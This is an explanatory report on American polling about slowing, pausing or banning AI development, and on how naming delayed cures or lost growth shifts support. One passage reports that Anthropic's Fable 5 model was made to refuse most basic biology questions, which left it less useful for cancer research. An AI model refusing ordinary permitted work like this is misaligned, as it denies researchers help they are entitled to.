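# How naming economic and medical benefits changes support for AI slowdowns

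## What the polls ask and what a stated cost adds

Since early 2023, pollsters have asked Americans whether the development of artificial intelligence (AI) should slow down or stop for a time, and majorities have usually said that it should. The idea became widely known that March, when more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Donald Trump resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage.

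If AI delivers what its developers promise, slowing it would delay some medical treatments and reduce economic growth. Most poll questions don't mention these losses. Baseline items ask about slowing or stopping AI without mentioning a cost. Cost items name something that people would lose, such as cures, growth or jobs. Feasibility items raise doubt about whether anyone would obey a halt or could enforce it. The large majorities in the headlines come mostly from baseline items, so they don't show how many supporters would remain if the question mentioned a cancer drug arriving five years late.

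### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown is any policy that slows AI development without stopping it, such as a rule that requires months of safety testing before each release. A pause is a temporary stop to developing more powerful AI systems, usually until developers meet some condition such as proof of safety. A ban prohibits building a class of AI systems, with no end date unless the proposal states one. Bans often target superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

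In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish softer regulation, which limits some applications or slows development without direct enforcement, from stronger regulation, which means immediate bans. A person can easily want the first and reject the second. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

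Polls often don't distinguish between different views on slowing AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) gives a single figure for a bill that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so readers can't tell how many voters wanted both and how many wanted only one. Other polls ask only about pace. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not endorsed any policy, although news coverage tends to treat that answer as an endorsement.

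### Three recent baselines

The best-known 2026 figure on the pace of AI comes from a regular poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026), which interviewed 1,549 US adult citizens on 9–11 May. In answer to "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?", 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. YouGov (2026) reported little partisan difference, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans saying "too fast". The difference by age was somewhat larger, with 64% of adults under 30 saying so, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over.

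Other pollsters get lower figures. Ortutay and Sanders report 64% from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) has one of the clearer questions about a policy rather than a feeling. Verasight, a survey company, interviewed 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" and applied the pause, until tougher rules were in force, to AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks". Of those interviewed, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure, so net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed) was 51 points. Nearly half of the supporters,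 31% of the whole sample, were only "somewhat" in favour, and a stated cost could presumably move them most easily. The question also mixes categories, because it measures support for a pause but covers systems that come close to most definitions of superintelligence.

The third baseline comes from a poll that asked about superintelligence by name. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette at the end of September 2026. The firm defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It found that 58% opposed companies building such a system and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. People can oppose companies building superintelligence without wanting a law against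 it, so the 58% doesn't quite measure support for a ban. The sampling error is also larger than in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. That survey had a margin of error of 2.2 points, which implies about 3.1 points for a sample half the size.

### How the format can move an answer

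Verasight asked respondents whether they supported or opposed a single proposal, with no alternative to weigh against it. The introduction matters a good deal in this format, because "some experts have proposed" gives the pause expert backing without mentioning any experts who oppose it. Survey researchers call the resulting pressure a demand effect, in which respondents sense which answer the pollster wants and give it.

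Agree-or-disagree questions are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less thought than finding an objection. A poll that asks whether people agree that AI should slow down will therefore tend to overstate support for a slowdown, and a poll that uses the opposite statement will tend to overstate opposition.

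A second poll three weeks after the first, The Economist/YouGov (2026), used this format for five statements about AI. Some 65% agreed that AI will open up ways of doing things "that we cannot even imagine today", and 54% agreed that it will change jobs as earlier tools did, letting people do more. Only 22% agreed that "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die", while 50% disagreed. Anyone who agreed with all five statements must be among that 22%, so at most 22% of respondents agreed with everything. That limit doesn't apply to milder acquiescence, where people lean towards "agree" only when a statement sounds reasonable, as most statements about AI safety do.

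Forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between two stated positions, remove the tendency to agree with whatever statement is offered, but their results depend on the rival position. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 chose careful development to manage potential risks and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A voter who wanted moderate speed with some safeguards had to choose one of these, and the word "careful" made the first option easy to choose.

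Poll results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, put almost the same pace question to 6,594 people in March 2026 as The Economist and YouGov did in May, but allowed that answer. It found that 57% said too fast, 26% the right pace, 2% too slow and 15% not sure. The shares for "the right pace" and "too slow" were nearly the same as in May. The share for "too fast" was 14 points below May's 71%, a difference close to the 15% who were not sure, so people without a settled view may choose "too fast" when they have to pick an answer. Comparing polls by different firms, with different samples and two months apart, cannot prove this, but it is a reason to treat 71% as near the top of the plausible range.

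Finally, some questions use "even if" clauses, which attach a concession to one of the answers, as in slowing AI down even if something else suffers. This is the simplest way to turn a baseline item into a cost item. How strongly the clause tests support depends on the concession it names and on how closely respondents read it. Someone who has already decided at the word "safety" may give the rest of the sentence little weight.

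### Wording effects in 2023

The first wave of polling shows that answers can shift a lot even when the question mentions no specific loss. On 3 April 2023, days after the open letter, YouGov (2023) described the letter to 20,810 US adults, quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The pause had 69% support.

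Critics objected that the question cited only the letter's supporters and their fears. YouGov responded with a split-sample experiment among 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April, randomly assigning them different wordings so that any gap in the answers could be attributed to the wording. One group got the question with no mention of the letter, and another got the original. A third got the original plus a statement that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society".

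On 14 April, the think tank Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral version of YouGov's question (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). It wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, where YouGov had said more than 1,000, and added a short counter-argument from "other technology leaders". It recruited 2,444 usable respondents through the online platform Prolific and adjusted the answers statistically to match the US adult population.

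| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Supporters among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April, letter described | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, bare question | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, letter described | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, letter and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April, neutral wording | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

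Elsey and Moss give the range across YouGov's three wordings as 58–61%, though YouGov's own article puts the low end a point lower. They suggest that their more neutral framing may explain their lower figure, and it probably explains part of it. Their extra "neutral" answer may also have contributed, but it cannot explain the whole gap, because support was nine points lower than in YouGov's balanced version and only four of those points went to the middle, while opposition rose by five. YouGov had also quoted critics, but oddly, the quotation made almost no difference. Perhaps critics who are themselves technology leaders undercut some of the letter's authority in a way that anonymous critics do not. The two organisations also drew on different pools of respondents, so wording may not explain all of the difference.

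Adding legal force may also lower support. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 49% favoured "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. AI Impacts, a research group that lists the poll, describes the institute as a pro-caution advocacy organisation. The result is close to the Rethink Priorities one, even though the institute wanted a high number.

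### When the only stated cost is slowness

A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank focused on technological rivalry between countries, offered US adults two positions, each with a stated drawback. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible at the expense of those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

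The question measures priorities well, because each option includes a concession and the format leaves little room for acquiescence. But the majority gives up only speed, and for people who already think AI is moving too fast, that is closer to a second reason to choose the same answer than a sacrifice. The question doesn't mention patients waiting longer for a treatment or households going without income, so the 80% result cannot show how people would weigh either against safety. The item therefore belongs with the baselines here.

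The choice was also lopsided in other ways. To pick the losing position, respondents had to accept weaker rules, in a survey where 97% said that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. The winning position combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen bank details would have picked it too. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not cover which specific rules people wanted to keep.

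The survey results bear indirectly on one real cost, a narrower American lead in AI. Some 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% chose rules over speed, so at least 59% held both views. Many of them could presumably see that slower development might narrow the American lead, and they chose the rules anyway. But the pollsters did not ask about that conflict directly, and some respondents may have assumed that the country could keep its lead at a slower pace.

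### Why a gap between two polls is weak evidence

With so few questions that name a cost, it is tempting to take a baseline from one poll and a cost item from another and to read the difference as the effect of the cost. Simple arithmetic already limits this. A margin of error of 3.5 points means that, if a pollster drew many random samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 3.5 points of the true one. When two independent polls each have such an error, the margin of the difference between them is the square root of the two squared margins added together:

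margin of difference = √(m₁² + m₂²)

In an Economist/YouGov poll in early May 2026, 71% said that AI was moving too fast. In another, from 29 May to 1 June, 65% said "too quickly". Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference is √(12.25 + 12.25), or about 4.9 points. The six-point fall is a little larger than that, and a reader could conclude that worry had eased within three weeks.

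Concern about the pace of AI probably had not fallen since May. The later poll included a "don't know" option with the question "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and 12% chose it. Among those who gave an opinion, 74% said "too quickly", three points more than in May. YouGov (2026) still found a majority for that answer in every age group and among supporters of both parties. A gap between polls can therefore exceed the margin of error and still come from an added "don't know" option. Suppose another poll, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, stated a cost and found 60% support for the pause that 67% supported in the Verasight survey. The seven-point gap would exceed its 4.7-point margin of error, but it would be hardly larger than the shift the "don't know" option seems to have caused.

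Support also varied when the wording stayed the same. YouGov's original pause question found 69% support on 3 April 2023 and 61% about a week later. That eight-point drop is twice the largest gap between the three wordings that the firm tested side by side. YouGov points out that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release. The second also covered citizens rather than all adults, and asked about human extinction before the pause instead of after it. Yet the share at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race was 46% both times. The margin of error does not account for these differences in timing, population and question order, or for bias in who joins an online panel, which Elsey and Moss warn that weighting cannot always correct.

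A split-sample experiment avoids most of these problems because only the wording differs between groups, but it needs many respondents. YouGov's three groups had about 333 members each, so the margin of error was at least 5.4 points for each result and 7.6 for the difference between any two. Support was 61% without the critics' line about "enormous social and economic benefits" and 60% with it, but the true effect could have been a drop of eight points. The added text also said that the letter overstated the risks, so even a clear drop could not have been attributed to the lost benefits alone. Reducing the margin of error for the difference to five points would take about 770 respondents for each wording.

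## Three readings of the majority for restraint

People who look at the same polls disagree about how the majority would react to losing some of AI's economic and medical benefits. Some expect it to hold, some expect it to shrink, and others think it depends on which alternatives are offered. Most of the people quoted below were arguing about policy or campaign tactics rather than polling, so their views of the public are partly inferred.

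### Durable support

On this view, Americans have heard the promises and want AI slowed anyway. The heads of AI companies have advertised the benefits for years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If hearing about cures were enough to turn people against a slowdown, this publicity should have had some effect by now. In the late May Economist/YouGov poll, 65% of respondents expected AI to open up unimagined possibilities and 65% thought it was advancing too quickly, so at least 30% must have held both views.

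In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026), Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, hopes for delays in building superhuman AI, even though she has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Carriers have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. Amodei, an early mentor of hers, later predicted that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%. At 35, a few weeks before the essay appeared, she had her ovaries removed.

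Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. An AI system can play chess against itself endlessly, but data on cancer come from experiments and clinical trials that take years. She adds that most AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than company leaders do. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but its other effects are arriving faster than institutions can handle them. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic feared that people would use it to make biological weapons and stopped it from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and the company shut it down.

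Pierson doubts that a slowdown would delay the cure by much, so she isn't simply trading a cure for safety. Someone else might fully believe Amodei's forecast and still choose to wait. Both would support a slowdown that "could delay cures", so they would give the same answer to a poll with that wording. Asking people to assume the cure was certain would separate the two better, since only the second person would be sure to keep supporting the slowdown.

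### Soft support

The opposite view is that most respondents have never considered what a slowdown would give up, and that support will shrink once opponents mention it. Some people who want AI slowed have a version of this worry. Clare (2023) set it out in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety advocates write. He drew a comparison with residents who fight new housing near their homes. They seldom say they oppose building. Instead, they ask for homes that are affordable, please the neighbours and spare wildlife, which is hard to argue against. Clare argued that a bare demand for a pause is easier to attack, because opponents can describe it as a demand to end progress.

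Several people who replied to Clare's post were not convinced. One thought housing was a poor comparison because it involves no rivalry between countries and builders are much less powerful than AI companies. The same person pointed to Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group whose demand for net-zero British emissions by 2025 may have helped make the 2050 target mainstream. Another argued that an indefinite pause was a moderate position given how worried the public already was. A third cited the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, in which 70% wanted AI regulated and 51% supported a pause. The gap between those figures is smaller than the housing comparison would suggest.

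Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, is harsher in *Press Play To Continue*, a response to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres. He argues that the attention pause proposals are getting does not mean lasting political support. Their backers come from the left and right flanks, while moderates can easily show that they favour growth by condemning them. Within hours of the bill's introduction, he writes, Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman were rejecting it in terms like "idiocy" and "China First". He also disputes the climate comparison, because he thinks a radical demand helps only moderates who want a milder version of it, and he sees no such moderates here.

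Leicht's evidence is about legislators, and a bill can fail in Congress even if most voters like it. But his evidence is a fair guide to what voters would hear in a campaign. They would also hear his practical objection that a pause needs a treaty, and that the industry could move to a single country that refused to join.

Another argument that support for a slowdown is soft is based on health spending. Participants in online debates about the timing of AI have pointed out that people spend far more on health care and medical research than on preventing human extinction. If spending reveals what people value, they care much more about their own survival than about a remote catastrophe, and they should turn against a slowdown when they learn that it delays treatments.

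Participants in the debate also roughly calculated how much a delay would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, someone who counts only people alive today, and counts them equally, should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. Most people don't reason like that, and participants who guessed the threshold for someone with ordinary values gave figures from 0.01% to 1%. Because these guesses differ by a factor of 100, we can't use the spending argument to estimate how many people would change their minds.

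The argument would also imply that people hardly mind dying of old age, since very little money goes to research labelled "anti-ageing". Defenders answer that much ordinary medicine already serves the old. A more serious objection is that households can buy drugs but not a slower AI industry, so low spending on catastrophic risk may only show that they have no way to pay for protection. The argument is still a reason to expect that naming delayed cures in a question will lower support for a slowdown more than naming most other drawbacks.

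### Conditional support

People may also want AI developed safely and choose a pause because it is the only option offered that seems safe. The AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) fits this reading. About 8 in 10 adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most said the same about growing the economy. People who hold both views have reason to prefer a policy that offers safety and growth together.

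Clare proposed something similar as a remedy. He suggested asking companies to prove that unusually large models with surprising capabilities are safe before releasing them, and presenting the goal as safe progress. One critic replied that nobody yet knows how to prove this, so the demand would amount to a pause. If the critic is right, some people who support a safety standard would be supporting a halt without realising it, and their support could be just as soft.

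The same disagreement appeared in responses to *The costs of caution*, an essay on how caution could delay a cure for cancer. One reader accepted that some patients would miss a treatment that arrived a few years late, and compared this with the limits societies already place on risky virus research. The reader wanted neither an all-out race nor a complete halt.

Amodei is the best-known advocate of such a middle course. In his September essay he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting", and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI systems safer. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing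 and how fast AI may improve itself. A middle course sounds best to people who expect AI to turn out well, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

None of this shows that the public agrees with Amodei. Finding out requires a poll that offers a middle option, as the AI Policy Institute's did in June 2026. The conditional view is also the hardest to disprove, since almost any result can fit the claim that answers depend on the alternatives. Testing it requires specifying in advance which alternatives would change people's answers, and in which direction.

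### Who stood to gain in autumn 2026

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. President Donald Trump rejected it within days, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

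Trump had reasons to hope that support for a slowdown was weak. He sees lightly regulated AI as a boost to the economy, and the midterm elections were less than seven weeks away. If voters would stop supporting a slowdown once they heard about lost growth or a Chinese lead, he could resist one with little political risk. That argument suited his own party best, since Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate growth and competition with China as highly important. Relying on it was still risky, since 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to Fortune.

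Campaigners needed the majority to look durable, because lawmakers are more likely to back a pause if voters won't punish them for it later. The majority could also help campaigners without a new law. A supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, replying to Clare's post, said that stigma could deprive the industry of funding, talent and prestige. That gives campaigners a reason to publicise the baseline poll questions and leave out the economic and medical benefits that a slowdown would sacrifice.

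A conditional majority suited the companies best, because it would let them keep building under rules they had helped write. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He added that AI companies could face large product-liability claims if their systems enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump's suspicion is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. He asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the whole thing a hoax.

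Amodei's essay gives some support to Sacks. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is attractive to a company that is ahead. But Anthropic also slowed down on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when it had reason both to look careful and to avoid falling behind. Not every company leader wanted a slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, called the risks overblown.

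These interests are a reason to check who paid for a poll and who wrote its questions, but they don't show which view of the public is right.

### Where the predictions differ

A simple model helps to separate the three views. Suppose that someone favours a pause when

p × B − C > V

where B is the benefit of a pause that works, p is the chance that it works, C is the cost the person has in mind, and V is the value of the best alternative on offer. If the only alternative is to carry on as now, V is zero. Naming a lost cure or lost income raises C, doubts about enforcement lower p, and a good middle option raises V.

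If support is durable, most supporters have already taken C into account or don't believe in it, and the left side stays well above zero. If support is soft, many supporters have not considered C and would change their minds when they saw it. If support is conditional, supporters prefer a pause to carrying on as now, but prefer a good middle option to a pause.

If support in the Verasight poll fell from 67% to 50%, the 17-point loss would equal more than half of the 31% who were only somewhat in favour. Net support would drop from 51 points to 34 if everyone who left became unsure, or to 17 if they all became opponents. A fall of under five points would fit durable support, and a fall of between five and 17 points would mean that the majority was partly soft. These thresholds are only rough markers, because the people quoted above gave none.

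Even firm supporters of a halt could abandon it if they expect others to ignore it, because someone willing to wait longer for a cure in return for safety may refuse to wait if the halt won't make them safer. A large drop on a feasibility item is therefore weaker evidence of soft support than the same drop on a cost item. A move to a middle option is also ambiguous, because people without a firm view often choose the middle. A question that also names a cost is more informative, because it tests whether total support for restraint holds up.

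The evidence has to answer five questions:

| Question | If support is durable | If support is soft | If support is conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does support for a pause fall when the question names a delayed cure? | Under 5 points | 17 points or more | Only a little, if the alternative is to carry on as now |
| Does lost income have a similar effect? | Yes, also small | Large, but perhaps smaller than for cures | Small, unless another option protects income |
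| How far does support fall when the question raises doubts about enforcement? | Perhaps further than for a cure | A long way | Furthest when a more workable policy is on offer |
| What happens to support for a pause when a middle option appears? | Most supporters stay | Many leave, often for lack of a firm view | Most leave for the middle option |
| With a middle option and a stated cost, does total support for restraint hold? | Yes, and much of it stays with the pause | No, many choose faster development | Yes, mostly behind the middle option |

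## Delayed cures and scientific breakthroughs

No published American poll seems to include a question on whether people would still want AI slowed if that delayed a cure for a named disease or held up treatments for a stated number of years. Pollsters have come close by asking people to weigh caution against unspecified "breakthroughs", mentioning life-saving drugs before asking about safety rules, and asking whether AI that finds cures should be easier to develop. These questions don't measure how far support for a pause would fall, but together they narrow the range of plausible answers.

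### Slow and right, or fast with mistakes

The closest survey question comes from the 2025 Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey about corporate reputations by the news site Axios and the polling firm Harris. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and "get it right the first time", even if this delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly and speed up breakthroughs, "even at the price of mistakes along the way". AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that the poll surveyed 2,123 adults in May. That headline overstates the result, because Harris asked how companies should build AI, not whether it was advancing too quickly.

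The word "breakthroughs" leaves the loss vague. It could mean a cancer drug or a better phone assistant, delayed by three months or 20 years. The fast option also had a drawback, while people who chose the slow option could assume it would work, since companies would "get it right". In the simple model set out earlier, this puts p, the chance that restraint succeeds, close to one. "Get it right" also suggests ordinary workmanship. A respondent worried about chatbots giving wrong answers would have picked the slow option as readily as one worried about catastrophe, and neither had to favour a law or a pause.

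Other polls give a rough idea of how much the word "breakthroughs" might have lowered support. When Gallup named slower development as the only drawback, 80% chose to keep safety and data-security rules and 11% were unsure. If the unsure had been made to choose, support would have been between 80% and 91%, which is three to 14 points above the 77% in the Axios Harris poll. A Fox News poll asked people to choose between careful development and staying ahead of China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development, about three points above the Axios Harris figure. The questions differ in so many ways that these gaps may have nothing to do with breakthroughs. But a fall of 17 points, the rough marker for soft support, would mean that 94% chose the slow option when breakthroughs weren't mentioned, and none of the baseline items on slowing AI comes that high. The result therefore suggests that support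 is more likely durable than soft, at least when the loss is this vague.

Among baby boomers, who were roughly in their sixties and seventies, 91% chose the slow option, compared with 77% of Generation X, 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials, who still favored it by 26 points. This pattern is odd if people had medicine in mind, because older people are more likely to need a new treatment soon and so should have minded a delay most. Perhaps they valued caution more, or perhaps the word "breakthroughs" didn't make them think of their own health. The May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll found that older adults are also more cautious when a question mentions no loss.

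### Questions that mention drugs or diseases

University of Maryland researchers were more specific about the medical benefits in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Before giving their views, respondents read that AI might "create new life-saving drugs", spot tumours sooner than doctors now can and make roads safer. They then read about the dangers and considered a proposal to require that AI programs that make important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or insurance claims, be tested before general use.

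Respondents then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it. One opposing argument was that so much caution would hurt innovation and that "we could lose out on many possible benefits of AI". About 60% found it at least somewhat convincing. Yet 79% favoured the proposal in the end and 20% opposed it, so at least 39% must have supported it despite finding that argument convincing. More respondents, 69%, found it convincing that federal officials could build their own bias into the tests. Each of the five arguments in favour convinced even more, between 77% and 84%.

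This is also evidence of durable support, but respondents gave up less than it may seem. Testing software that decides on loans wouldn't delay a new drug, so respondents could back the proposal and still keep the medical gains they had just read about. The researchers also gave everyone the same briefing, so there was no comparison group that hadn't heard about the drugs, and nobody can say whether support would otherwise have been 80% or 90%.

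The Maryland questionnaire and a question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) both compared testing AI with testing new medicines. In the institute's poll, 68% of likely voters preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight. The opposing arguments mentioned red tape and slower innovation, but not cures. The comparison probably helps the cautious side because it reminds people of a delay they are used to, the wait for drugs to be approved as safe.

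Voters respond differently when a question names a medical use of AI and no danger. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, paid for the *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025), which surveyed 1,170 likely voters on 6–10 February 2025. Half said it should be easier for companies to develop AI that "helps researchers find cures for rare diseases", 10% said it should be more difficult, 20% wanted to keep things the same and 20% were unsure. In the same poll, 57% wanted more regulation of AI in general, so at least 47% wanted more regulation without wanting this medical AI to be harder to develop.

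The Cicero Institute result is consistent with conditional support, since many people seem to want AI restrained except in medicine. But cures may not be especially persuasive. Voters were almost as supportive of AI for disaster prediction, air traffic safety and government efficiency, with 48% saying it should be easier to develop. Only 34% said the same about AI for national security. Naming a civilian benefit may be enough to win sympathy, especially when the question mentions no risk from making development easier.

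### How much people value medical progress

When people pick AI's benefits from a list, they most often choose medical progress. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) between 1 November and 11 December 2025, asking them to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Some 48% chose curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's. The next most popular hope, helping people with disabilities, got 36%. If people had picked at random, each hope would have got about 18%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the promise of AI cures, but the ranking is plausible. The Cicero Institute had a similar result, with 40% of voters naming medicine as the area of AI progress that most excited them.

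In the same survey, 44% of respondents ranked prioritising safety over growth among the top three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, and 27% ranked slowing AI development for safety among them. The 27% is not directly comparable with the 67% who backed a pause in the Verasight survey, because it leaves out people who wanted a slowdown but cared more about three other measures, such as legal liability, independent watchdogs and prioritising safety over growth. Many people seem to find slowing AI acceptable but prefer other remedies, which again fits conditional support.

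Anthropic's published totals don't show whether people who hope for cures are less keen on slowing AI. The 48% and the 27% could be entirely separate groups, or nearly all of the 27% could belong to the 48%. Comparing individual answers would be a simple first check on the claim that support is soft. With almost 52,000 respondents, even a small difference would be visible, though it would only be a correlation. Anthropic reports that people who use AI every day both at work and at home, about 6% of Americans, were much less likely to want it slowed or stopped. Experiencing the benefits may weaken support for restraint, but people who adopt a technology early probably liked it more to begin with.

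The public affairs firm Narrative Strategies (2026) polled 1,033 registered voters online on 19–22 June 2026, asking about both the appeal of medical progress and the speed of AI development. When asked which of two statements came closer to their view, a quarter of voters said the United States should "move quickly on AI so we can lead the world and secure its benefits", while 68% preferred to "move carefully" so that the country could understand and manage the risks. The other 7% were unsure.

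Voters then picked up to two benefits of AI that mattered most to them personally. Better medical or scientific research came first with 33%, one point ahead of faster access to information. Voters had chosen between speed and care before they saw medical research listed as a benefit, so they could have taken "benefits" to mean anything. "Carefully" is also easier to accept than a pause, since it doesn't specify a rule or a length of delay. The result is compatible with durable support but fits conditional support better, because it shows people choosing a cautious way forward rather than a halt.

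Later in the same poll, 52% said they were excited about AI discovering and developing new medicines, and 26% were worried. But when Narrative Strategies asked for voters' top concern about the health care system, only 8% chose the availability of new treatments and breakthroughs, while 42% chose out-of-pocket costs or insurance premiums. When asked what would help their families, 41% of voters said faster and more accurate diagnosis, and 27% said faster development of new medicines.

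These answers complicate the argument from health spending. Americans spend heavily on health, but much of what bothers them is the cost of existing care. People notice a bill more readily than a possible delay to a cure. Someone with an untreatable illness would feel differently, and may be among the 33% who said that medicines for rare or untreatable conditions would be most helpful.

Most people also think AI companies want to advance medicine. On 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for various purposes. Some 71% said yes to making "scientific and medical advancements", 78% to replacing human workers, and 78% to giving the companies themselves more power. At least 49% must therefore have said yes to both medical advancements and power. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure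 AI is used appropriately* (2026) described power and the replacement of workers as the top motives people saw.

The answers modestly support the durable reading, because if most people already believe the companies have medical aims, they would learn little from an advertisement about cures. Belief in those aims was highest among people aged 65 and over, at 79%, so older Americans' caution probably doesn't come from ignorance of the medical promises. But people can believe that companies are trying to advance medicine without expecting them to succeed. In September, though, CBS News found both optimism about AI's scientific advances and a wish to slow its development.

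Many people also worry about using AI for science. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. While 45.4% thought it would make life better for the average person, 34.9% thought it would make life worse. Many respondents therefore doubt the premise of a question that presents delayed breakthroughs purely as a loss, and some may regard slower AI research as a gain.

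### Medical AI and the systems a pause would stop

People who want cures would not necessarily trade safety for them. In the Narrative Strategies poll, at least 20% of voters must have been both excited about AI developing medicines and in favour of moving carefully. They may have weighed faster cures against safety and decided to wait, or they may have seen no conflict because they expected the medicines to come from AI that a pause would not affect.

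Most people probably imagine medical AI as a tool that does one job, such as finding tumours in scans or suggesting molecules that might work as drugs. Pause proposals usually target much more general systems. Verasight's question covered AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", and the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* concerns expert-level and superhuman systems. A program that only reads scans would fall outside Verasight's definition, even if it read them better than every radiologist.

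A supporter of a pause can therefore believe in AI cures and think that the pause would barely set back medicine. In the earlier model, C is close to zero for this person. They would back a pause in a baseline question and choose the slow option in the Axios Harris poll, as would someone who had accepted a long wait for a cancer drug. But the first supporter might change their mind if opponents persuaded them that the drug depended on the paused systems. Existing polls can't distinguish between these two supporters, so some of the support that looks durable could be soft.

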